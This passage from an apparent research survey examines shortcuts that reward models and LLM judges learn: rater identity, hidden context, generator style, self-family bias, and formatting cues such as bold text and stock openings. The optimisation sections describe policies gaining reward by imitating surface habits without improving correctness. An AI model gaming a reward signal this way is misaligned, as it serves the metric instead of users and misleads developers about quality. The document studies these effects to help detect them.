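If reward models relied heavily on recognising individual raters, they should do badly on raters whose labels they weren't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues tested this for InstructGPT by dividing their team of about 40 contractors into five groups, training reward models on four groups and testing them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The models predicted the preferences of unseen raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups.

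The loss is small compared with the drops of 12 to 23 points on OpenBookQA's unseen writers, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so 69.6% is close to the best one could expect. OpenAI also hired new raters from the same vendors. These raters had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did.

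Even the loss of 2.8 points doesn't show that the model recognised individual raters. A model that learns the average taste of four groups will usually predict those groups slightly better than a fifth group, including when prompts are assigned to raters at random.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of individual raters in that dataset, but the way OpenAI collected the data made such an effect unlikely. Customers wrote most of the prompts and contractors judged the answers, so few prompts could reveal their rater. The result doesn't apply to a chat service whose users rate answers to their own questions. The test also can't detect a preference that all the contractors shared. They worked from the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and the original team had passed the same screening test.

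Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, measured both how much raters differ and how much worse a model does on new raters. They used five datasets with more than 50 raters each. All the tasks were classification, but one is close to preference rating because people chose the funnier of two texts. They trained BERT either on the text alone or on the text plus a learned vector for each rater. They then retrained the text-only model on 70% of the raters and tested it on the other 30%.

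| Task | Known raters, text only | Known raters, text and rater | New raters, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| Emotion | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% |
| Funnier of two texts | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% |
| Inference | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% |

On the emotion task, giving the model the rater's identity added seven points, so people clearly labelled the same kinds of text differently. Yet the text-only model did almost as well on new raters, as expected if rater identity affects the label but can't be inferred from the text. The humour and inference tasks show the same pattern. The text-only model did noticeably worse on new raters only in the sentiment task, by about three points, and a leak is one possible cause.

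One weakness of splitting the data by rater is that the same text can end up in both the training and test sets, because several people rated each text. This overlap makes the test on new raters easier.

Neither study shows what happens when prompts are tied to raters. A developer could check this more directly by first running dataset classification with raters, or groups of raters, as the sources. If the classifier succeeds, the developer can have each group judge some of the prompts that normally go to the others. A reward model that has learned to recognise groups will do worse on those swapped prompts than on the usual ones, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's model did on mismatched pairs.

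### Hidden context

Raters can cause problems for a reward model even when its input does not identify them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a preference but is missing from the model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity, the date of the comparison and the rater's objective. If the input reveals the context, the model can use it as a shortcut. Otherwise the model has to combine the conflicting preferences into one score.

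They prove how the merging works in an idealised case with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to be compared. The learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

Here *A* is the set of possible responses and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons in which *a* beats *b*, averaged over the hidden context. The Borda count depends on how often a response wins but not on how much the result matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off and would mostly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of −1 for each of the 80% of users who don't need it, because it annoys them, and 10 for each of the other 20%. Its average value per user is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8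 × 1 = 1.2, but a response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model learns to score it lower.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when some context is hidden, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. But if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking usually agrees with the average benefit.

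Pooling also hides who holds which preference. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes earlier work that compared one rater who liked short and long texts, but not medium-length ones, with a pair of raters, one who liked short texts and one who liked long ones. Models trained on the two sets of preferences behaved very differently.

*PEBS* (2026) points out that raters use a scale from 0 to 100 in different ways, and that standard training ignores who gave each score, so it can treat differences in how raters use the scale as differences in response quality. A generous rater's extra points cancel out only when the same rater scores both of the responses being compared.

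To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They then calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]}$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average score of response *a* and $\hat\sigma^2(a)$ is the variance of its possible scores. A value near 1 means that the text explains most of the variation. On HH-RLHF, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but it fell to 0.53 when the two were combined. A second version of the method gave lower values with the same pattern.

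The researchers collected jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe response to each with a harmful one. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of cases after training on helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on harmlessness labels, and 25.1% after training on a mixture of the two. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range of possible scores, instead of at the average, lowered that last rate to 13.4% in the better version. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

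Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the 25.1% to merging two objectives. Part of it could instead come from a shortcut, because HH-RLHF's prompts partly reveal which objective the rater followed. A model that had learned to apply the helpfulness standard to innocent-looking requests would also apply it to a jailbreak disguised as one. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Raters working from the same instructions also disagree often. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair, so differences in prompts can't explain the disagreement. Raters disagreed more than mildly about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of these disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while formatting contributed to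 20% and 32%. Standard reward models gave the winning response about as large an advantage on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. If raters with different tastes also judged different kinds of prompt, a reward model could learn one group's taste in length or formatting as a rule for the kind of prompt that group judged.

### Raters who change

This section has so far assumed that each rater's preferences are stable. Two papers from 2026 question that assumption, one with data and the other with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.

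Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, 19.9% of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% of pairs differed by at least 15 points.

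The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because it includes pairs of prompts with meaningful differences, for which different ratings could be correct. Among the pairs the researchers judged equivalent, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person rated instructions for overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

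In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Random inconsistency would mostly average out over many raters, but a systematic difference like this doesn't. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since the removed raters also tend to be more lenient. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen it out by recruiting particular kinds of people.

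How the inconsistency affects a reward model depends on its cause. A mood that varies independently of the prompt adds noise. But wording is part of the input, so if one phrasing reliably makes raters more lenient, the model can learn to be more lenient about that phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train reward models, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve such models.

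Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, could shift raters' preferences toward responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They report no rater data and rely mainly on evidence of psychological strain among content moderators. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rate responses for reward models.

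Their model shows why such an effect would not need to be large. Suppose a share *f* of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, which raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response from *p*₀ by δ. The pooled probability is

$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

With *f* = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift, and training a language model against the reward can enlarge it. In the idealised case, the odds of the favoured response rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. All these inputs are illustrative.

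If raters work in clusters under the same conditions, their labels also provide less information than labels from the same number of independent raters. For clusters of 200 people with a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't increase the bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure. The bias also wouldn't show up as disagreement, because raters who have shifted in the same direction still agree with one another.

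The proposed audit checks whether raters' preferences change within a work session, after heavy exposure to sensitive prompts, or around the time instructions or models change. These checks need timestamps and, ideally, rater IDs and records of who received which tasks. Outsiders seldom have this data, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose comparing public models to see whether some offer unusually strong validation on prompts about distress but not on neutral ones. That comparison is much less informative about raters, because a company may have designed its model to respond warmly to people in distress.

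## Reward models that recognise the generator

A response in a preference dataset usually carries traces of the language model that generated it, but none of the rater who judged it. Many of these datasets pair responses from different models. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn which generator tends to win, and score responses by which model seems to have written them.

### Telling language models apart

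In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied dataset classification to chatbots. They collected responses to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two models, as in a preference pair, accuracy was at least 97.2% for every combination.

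To find out which features reveal the model that wrote a response, the researchers altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each version. They used another language model to translate, paraphrase and summarise the responses.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
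| Paraphrased responses | 91.4% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Guessing | 20.0% |

Word choice is a strong clue, since the classifier does well even on shuffled words. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But translating the responses replaced every English word and lowered accuracy by only about five points. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning reveals the model more than exact wording does. That may be too strong, because a translation also preserves a response's length and level of detail. Summarising removes much of both, and lowered accuracy far more than translating did. Either way, paraphrasing a preference dataset would not hide which model wrote the responses.

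Responses from the same model are much harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues varied only the sampling method, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, a classifier identified which of two methods produced a response with at most 59.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The difficulty was intermediate for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, which the classifier told apart with 59.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing.

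A model's habits also pass to other models through training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma, and a classifier distinguished the two copies with 98.9% accuracy. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling those two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A reward model that has learned to favour ChatGPT's style may therefore also favour models trained on ChatGPT's output.

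In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's traits, such as a preference, from teacher-generated data that seem unrelated to those traits. This is a different problem because it can happen with a single teacher and no preference labels, whereas the shortcut in this section needs at least two sources whose outputs are preferred at different rates.

### The generator-only baseline

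The source-only baseline for preference pairs predicts the winner from the two generators' identities. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the pairs in a dataset contrast generator A with generator B, and that A wins 75% of them. In the other 20%, both responses come from the same generator. A reward model that sees only the generator picks A in every mixed pair and has to guess in the rest, so its accuracy is

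$$0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.5=0.70$$

A reward model that recognises the generator and always prefers A's response is right on every mixed pair that A wins and wrong on every one that B wins. It scores 50% on pairs from the same generator, but there are too few of these to lower its overall accuracy much.

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss would give this model a fixed gap between the two generators' scores:

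$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}=\ln 3\approx1.10$$

A better model would also use the text of the responses, adding that evidence to this gap. It would then score B's response higher only if the evidence in the text favoured that response by more than three to one.

With more than two generators, the baseline compares the two that produced each pair and picks the response from the one that won more often against the other in the training pairs. A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without the baseline's accuracy. Accuracy on pairs from the same generator, the counterpart of scoring within each hospital, is even more informative.

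### Benchmarks that generator identity predicts

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) calculated this baseline for three benchmarks that test reward models for generated video. In each benchmark, people chose the better of two videos, usually from different generators. The baseline took no video as input. The researchers also tested nine reward models, including VideoReward, which was trained on human preferences.

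| Benchmark | Generators | Generator identity alone | VideoReward | Best of the nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

VideoReward scored below the baseline on all three. A few other reward models matched or beat it on the first two benchmarks, but none came close on VBench-2.0. The baseline is this high because the generators differ so much in quality. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the weakest generator wins 16.8% of its comparisons and the strongest 80.9%.

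These figures show how much a reward model could gain by recognising generators, but not that any model does so. Li, He and colleagues looked for signs of it in VideoReward by comparing each VBench-2.0 generator's win rate under human judgements with its win rate under VideoReward's scores.

| Generator | Win rate in VideoReward's training data | Win rate according to people | Win rate according to VideoReward |
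|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 59.3% and 80.9% (two other versions) | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| CogVideo | 44.8% | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Sora | Absent | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | Absent | 47.6% | 41.1% |

VideoReward overrated both generators that appeared in its training data and underrated both that did not. Its win rate for CogVideo is also much closer to the one in its training data than to the human one. This makes it plausible, but far from established, that VideoReward learned a ranking of generators and carried it over to the new benchmark. With only four generators, the pattern has a one-in-eight chance of arising by luck. Part of it also has a simpler explanation. VideoReward's accuracy on this benchmark is close to guessing, and guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, which would raise CogVideo's and lower Sora's.

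The researchers' own benchmark, IsoVRBench, contains 8,000 pairs, each made of a video and a version altered in one of eight ways. Five of the alterations keep the same generator, and the other three render the prompt with a weaker one. On one of those three, seven of the nine reward models picked the stronger generator's video at least 77% of the time. When the researchers instead cut a video into six segments and shuffled them, no reward model preferred the original more than 60.8% of the time. Human raters always preferred the original.

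Poor results on shuffled videos don't by themselves show that a reward model uses a shortcut. GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, neither trained as a video reward model, did no better, so models of this kind may simply be bad at following the order of events. The GenAI-Bench results are stronger evidence, because they rank the nine reward models in exactly the same order as one of the weaker-generator tests. A developer who picks a reward model by its GenAI-Bench score may mostly be selecting for the ability to tell strong generators from weak ones.

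Li, He and colleagues also trained a reward model with the same design as VideoReward on 160,000 altered pairs, without human labels. On a larger set of VBench-2.0 pairs, it scored 60.1% to VideoReward's 56.3%, but it was 1.7 to 5.2 points behind on three other benchmarks. They then used each reward model to train a video generator. People preferred the generator trained with the new reward model in 56.2% of 240 judgements, three for each of 80 prompts. This advantage is small, and judgements of the same pair often differed.

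Text benchmarks can have the same weakness. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined EmoPrefer-V2, in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two model-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven generators wrote the descriptions, and the two in each pair come from different generators. The scores below are weighted F1, which is close to accuracy on these data.

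| Predictor | Score on 1,625 pairs |
|---|---|
| Length of the descriptions | 56.1 |
| Identity of the generators | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned model that reads the descriptions | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuned model that also receives video frames and sound | 66.8 |

The two fine-tuned models have about seven billion parameters, yet they barely beat a rule that uses only the generators' names. Their input doesn't include those names, but they could easily identify the generator from the description, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies did so 99.5% of the time.

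Yang and colleagues looked at the 552 pairs in which the human choice went against the generator that usually wins. The fine-tuned models chose the usual winner's description in 63% to 80% of these pairs. This is consistent with a generator shortcut but doesn't prove one. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of the 552 labels are probably mistakes, and a model that judged the descriptions well would disagree with those too. A model that had never seen the labels also chose the usual winner in 64% of these pairs, so some of the agreement must come from a preference that the models had before fine-tuning, whether for a style or for real quality. The case against the benchmark itself is stronger, because a model can do as well without the video as with it. A good score is therefore no evidence that a model checked either description against the clip.

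### Safety training on pairs from different models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied how training on such pairs affects language models. They fine-tuned six models with seven or eight billion parameters on general and safety data. They then built preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts in SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and trained each model on each set of pairs with DPO. They gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the model's reply the worst of five harmfulness ratings.

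| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset, chosen by people | Model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| From a larger model | Model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| From GPT-4o | Model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Best of six models of similar size | Worst of the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| From the dataset, chosen by people | From the dataset, rejected by people | 25.7% | 4–41% |
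| Best of 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst of the same 11 | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3% | 1–29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the rows that mention them. In the first three rows, the model's own response is always rejected without any comparison of the two responses, so the generator-only baseline would be 100%.

The loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, as expected with such an easy cue, while the loss on pairs of the model's own responses fell slowly and remained fairly high. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap, but the best and worst of the model's own responses overlapped much more. Once a model can tell GPT-4o's responses from its own by a wide margin, the GPT-4o pairs contribute little more to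 its training, so it has little chance to learn about safety from them.

Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the two are almost impossible to separate, the pairs may contain too little information about safety.

Average scores on ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the safety problem. In separate runs with prompts from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, each model's average score on five benchmarks varied by no more than two points between methods. Some individual scores changed more. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, one Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 47% when trained on the original pairs, but gained 11 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Because these runs were separate from those that produced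 the unsafe models, they don't show that the unsafe models had kept their general abilities.

The safety results may have an explanation other than a shortcut. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn safety best from data close to their own outputs, and GPT-4o's responses are very different from what a small model would write. If so, the pairs would fail even if the generator didn't predict the label.

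Two rows of the table help to test this because they use the same chosen responses. Attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time when people had written the rejected responses, and 56.5% of the time when the rejected responses were the model's own. The chosen responses were equally far from the model's own outputs in both rows, so that distance can't explain the rise. The shortcut can explain it, but so can mislabelling, because the models had already had some safety training and many of their rejected responses were probably safe. Those pairs would have taught the models to avoid even their own refusals.

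The comparison between a mixed pool and the model's own responses is fairer, since a reward model supplied the labels in both. Here the advantage of using one generator is much smaller, with an attack success rate of 14.3% for the model's own responses and 22.2% for the pool of 11 models. By Wang and colleagues' second measure, an attack success rate based on keywords, the pool did at least as well as the model's own responses for all six models. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable than keywords, which can miss a refusal in unusual words. Still, the study is strong evidence against labelling responses by their source, but only modest evidence against mixing generators when something else supplies the labels.

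The researchers also tried to find the cue. For one of the methods that always rejected the model's own response, they matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, stripped formatting marks, or kept only pairs with equally relevant responses. Attack success was 51% before these changes and between 49% and 60% after them, so none of the three explains the failure alone. A more direct experiment would take all responses from the same two outside models and vary only how often each model's response is chosen. The responses' distance from the trained model's outputs would then stay fixed, so any change in safety would come from the link between generator and label.

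### Rejected answers made by corruption

The two answers in a pair can also come from different processes instead of different models. An easy way to make a rejected answer is to damage a good one, and the damage can leave a recognisable mark. POVID, a dataset of questions about images, contains rejected answers made by inserting false details into correct answers.

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on POVID and two other datasets. The POVID model chose the right answer in 100% of new POVID pairs. A version trained and tested without the images scored 99.5%, even though telling whether a detail is false requires seeing the image. On pairs from one of the other datasets, the POVID model with images scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

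The inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so the reward model could learn to score answers with irrelevant details lower, whether or not those details were true. The text-only models still did very well when the researchers balanced answer lengths, so length doesn't explain the result. On the other two datasets, removing the images reduced performance by less than two points, though some of those answers may be recognisably bad from the text alone.

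Li, He and colleagues' altered videos carry a similar risk. Their reward models scored at least 99% on new prompts for six of the eight alterations, which could mean that the models had learned to spot the alteration. Their results on human-labelled benchmarks are better evidence that the models learned something useful, because those videos were not altered.

### Judges that favour their own family's text

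Developers often have a language model choose the better response in place of a human rater. If the judge favours text from its own model family, the labels will depend on the generator even when both responses are equally good.

A judge's bias toward its own model family is hard to measure, because a judge from a strong family has good reason to prefer that family's responses. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's responses in 9,312 comparisons. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi not at all, but the scores had a 0.95 correlation with the families' overall strength.

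Their corrected measure keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge:

$$\text{FPS}_f=P(f,f)-\frac13\sum_{j\ne f}P(j,f)$$

Here *P*(*j*, *f*) is the share of comparisons in which judge *j* prefers family *f*'s response, with ties counted as half. The corrected result was positive for every family, ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. The average lift would shift the preference split between two equally good generators from 50–50 to roughly 57–43. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a reward gap of about 0.27 between the two generators.

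Judges may prefer text from their own family partly because it is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, word by word, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the effect of a shared family shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

Newer models show a similar bias towards their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

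The judges weren't told who had written each answer, and revealing it reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. So they must have been responding to something in the answers. That could be a familiar style or a shared medical opinion, since a model that ranks a treatment as best will both recommend it and rate the recommendation highly. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' ratings, so their results show that the models disagreed but not which judges were closer to the truth.

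Human ratings help to settle that, but studies that use them disagree. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how far each judge departs from human labels, subtracts the same difference for unrelated judges, and finds that most judges still favour generators from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes a similar correction for three families of generators and finds no such preference in any of them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tests judges of text about images, reports that every model tested favoured its own output, with signs of a family preference among models based on Qwen.

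By contrast, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found little evidence that models favour their own text over other models' text. He reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and each chose between a description by a person and one by a model. After he accounted for how attractive each writer's text was and how strongly each chooser favoured model-written text in general, a model favoured its own text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points.

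The models' shared preference for GPT-4's writing was much larger. The five models chose its product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. For a preference dataset that mixes human and model writing, this matters more than a model's preference for its own family. A reward model trained on people's choices would score GPT-4's descriptions about 0.58 lower than the human ones, while one trained on the choices of the model that picked them least often would score them 1.21 higher.

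The conflicting results probably reflect different tasks and models. Żatuchin's data come from older models choosing between short descriptions, which leave little room for a judge to agree with its own reasoning. He also describes two earlier studies that give reasons for caution about large effects. He reports that a 2025 study found that strong judges mostly preferred their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers were right, and that a 2026 study found that only about half of previously reported cases held up under a stricter test. Judges seem to favour their own model family by a few points in some settings, but a developer can't assume that a particular judge does, or by how much.

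### If the stronger generator really is better

If A wins 75% of the time because it writes better responses, a reward model is right to use the generator's identity when choosing between a response from A and one from B. Authorship is then good evidence of quality, and an ideal predictor uses it under the Bayes formula. But developers mostly use reward models to train a language model or video generator, called the policy, and then every candidate comes from that policy.

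Li, He and colleagues' training runs are typical. For each prompt, the policy made eight videos, and training favoured the ones that scored above the group's average. Suppose a reward model scores candidate *i* as *q_i* + *b* *s_i*, where *q_i* is its quality, *s_i* is how much it resembles A's work on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is the gap learned from the mixed pairs. Compared with the group's average, the candidate scores

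$$r_i-\bar r=(q_i-\bar q)+b\,(s_i-\bar s)$$

If all the candidates resemble A equally, the last term is zero and the cue doesn't help rank them. The reward model then ranks them only as well as it ranks pairs from the same generator, which in the invented example was no better than guessing. If some candidates resemble A more than others, the last term rewards the policy for imitating A.

By the formula given for Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's raters, the odds of an A-like response over an equally good B-like one rise by a factor of exp(*b*/λ) at the idealised optimum. If *b* is ln 3 and the penalty strength λ is again 0.1, this factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

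Imitation could still improve the policy if the habits that identify A, such as explaining each step, also make its responses good. Many of the habits that Sun and colleagues found don't make responses better, and a policy can learn to open with "certainly" more easily than it can learn to answer correctly.

Li, Wen and colleagues tested a reward model by having it pick the best of 64 answers to each question, all generated by the same model.

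| Reward model trained on | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

The POVID model ranked every test pair from its own dataset correctly, but it made the answers worse on LLaVA-Bench, a test of helpfulness. It improved scores on the other two benchmarks, so it had learned something besides the mark of corruption. The model trained on VLFeedback scored only 87.1% on its own test pairs, but it was the most useful on all three benchmarks. A high score on pairs from different sources is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will rank one policy's responses.

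Knowing the generator is more useful in a service that sends each question to several models and shows the best answer, but even there the cue goes out of date. If B's developer releases a much better version that writes like the old one, the reward model will keep subtracting 1.10 from the new version's score.

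## Formatting and stock phrases in reward models

Reward models can also favour features that any writer can produce, such as length, lists, bold text, emojis, exclamation marks and stock openings like "Sure, here is". These features often start as one generator's habits, but a reward model that has learned to favour lists will score responses containing them higher, whoever wrote them. A preference for such features also affects training more reliably than a preference for one generator, because responses from a single policy almost always differ in length and formatting, even when they all resemble the same generator's output.

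### How surface features enter the data

Some formatting habits and stock phrases come from a generator's house style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, report that Gemma models use more emojis than Llama and Mistral models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about half of the models it studied rarely or never apologised when they refused a request. If the generator that wins most safety comparisons apologises when it refuses, "I'm sorry" becomes a clue to which response was chosen.

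The instructions given to the labeller also matter. GPT-4 labelled two of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. For AlpacaEval, it chose the better response overall, and the responses it preferred were 36% longer than the others. For UltraFeedback, it scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the preferred responses were only 13% longer. The two datasets contain different responses, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

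Artifacts can also enter in a third way, through the procedure for building preference pairs. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) balanced length and hedging words in its two harmful training sets but not in its control set. In the control set, 41% of chosen responses had an exclamation mark and no rejected responses did. The chosen responses were also more hedged. After a reward model was trained on this set, the correlation between its preference and the difference in hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

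Safety data often repeats a stock refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned language models on data that replaced one such sentence with 15 phrasings. The models then answered more of the harmless requests that look dangerous. They improved further when the training data gave only the reason for refusing, so repetition of one phrase was only part of the problem. The experiment did not involve reward models, but they often learn from similar text.

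### Measuring format preferences

Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in existing datasets. In 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected responses 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of preferred responses and 15.8% of rejected ones. They conclude that people and GPT-4 share most of these preferences and that GPT-4's are usually stronger. However, the gap for exclamation marks was smaller in GPT-4's AlpacaEval choices than in the human votes. These comparisons can't separate the effect of format from that of content, since a longer response may also be more complete.

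For each feature, they then took 200 responses that had it and removed only that feature. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
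| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 31% |

The reward models all favored bold text but differed on almost everything else, as one would expect if they had learned their preferences from different data. But their preferences only loosely matched their training data. In both FsfairX's data and UltraFeedback, rejected responses contained exclamation marks very slightly more often than chosen ones. FsfairX favored responses without exclamation marks, while Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, preferred the version with them 72% of the time.

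A controlled experiment gives better evidence that format preferences come from the data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from an UltraFeedback dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in format, with the formatted one labelled as better.

| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
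|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Seven biased pairs in a thousand were enough to create a strong preference for the format. The design probably made this easier than it would be in ordinary data, where some formatted responses are rejected. The responses in each added pair differed only in format, so the reward model could fit the label only by rewarding the format, and no other pairs contained that format to offset the effect.

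### Why optimisation amplifies format

A language model can add bold text to any answer, but it can't make any answer correct. A simple model shows what follows when a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*. Suppose the score is *q* + *bf*, where *q* is quality, *f* is the amount of formatting and *b* is the reward model's preference for it. If quality and formatting vary independently and follow normal distributions, the share of the gain in score that comes from formatting is

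$$\frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_q^2+b^2\sigma_f^2}$$

where σ_q and σ_f are the standard deviations of *q* and *f* among the responses. If formatting moves the score twice as much as quality does, 80% of the gain is formatting. Generating more responses increases the total gain but doesn't change this share.

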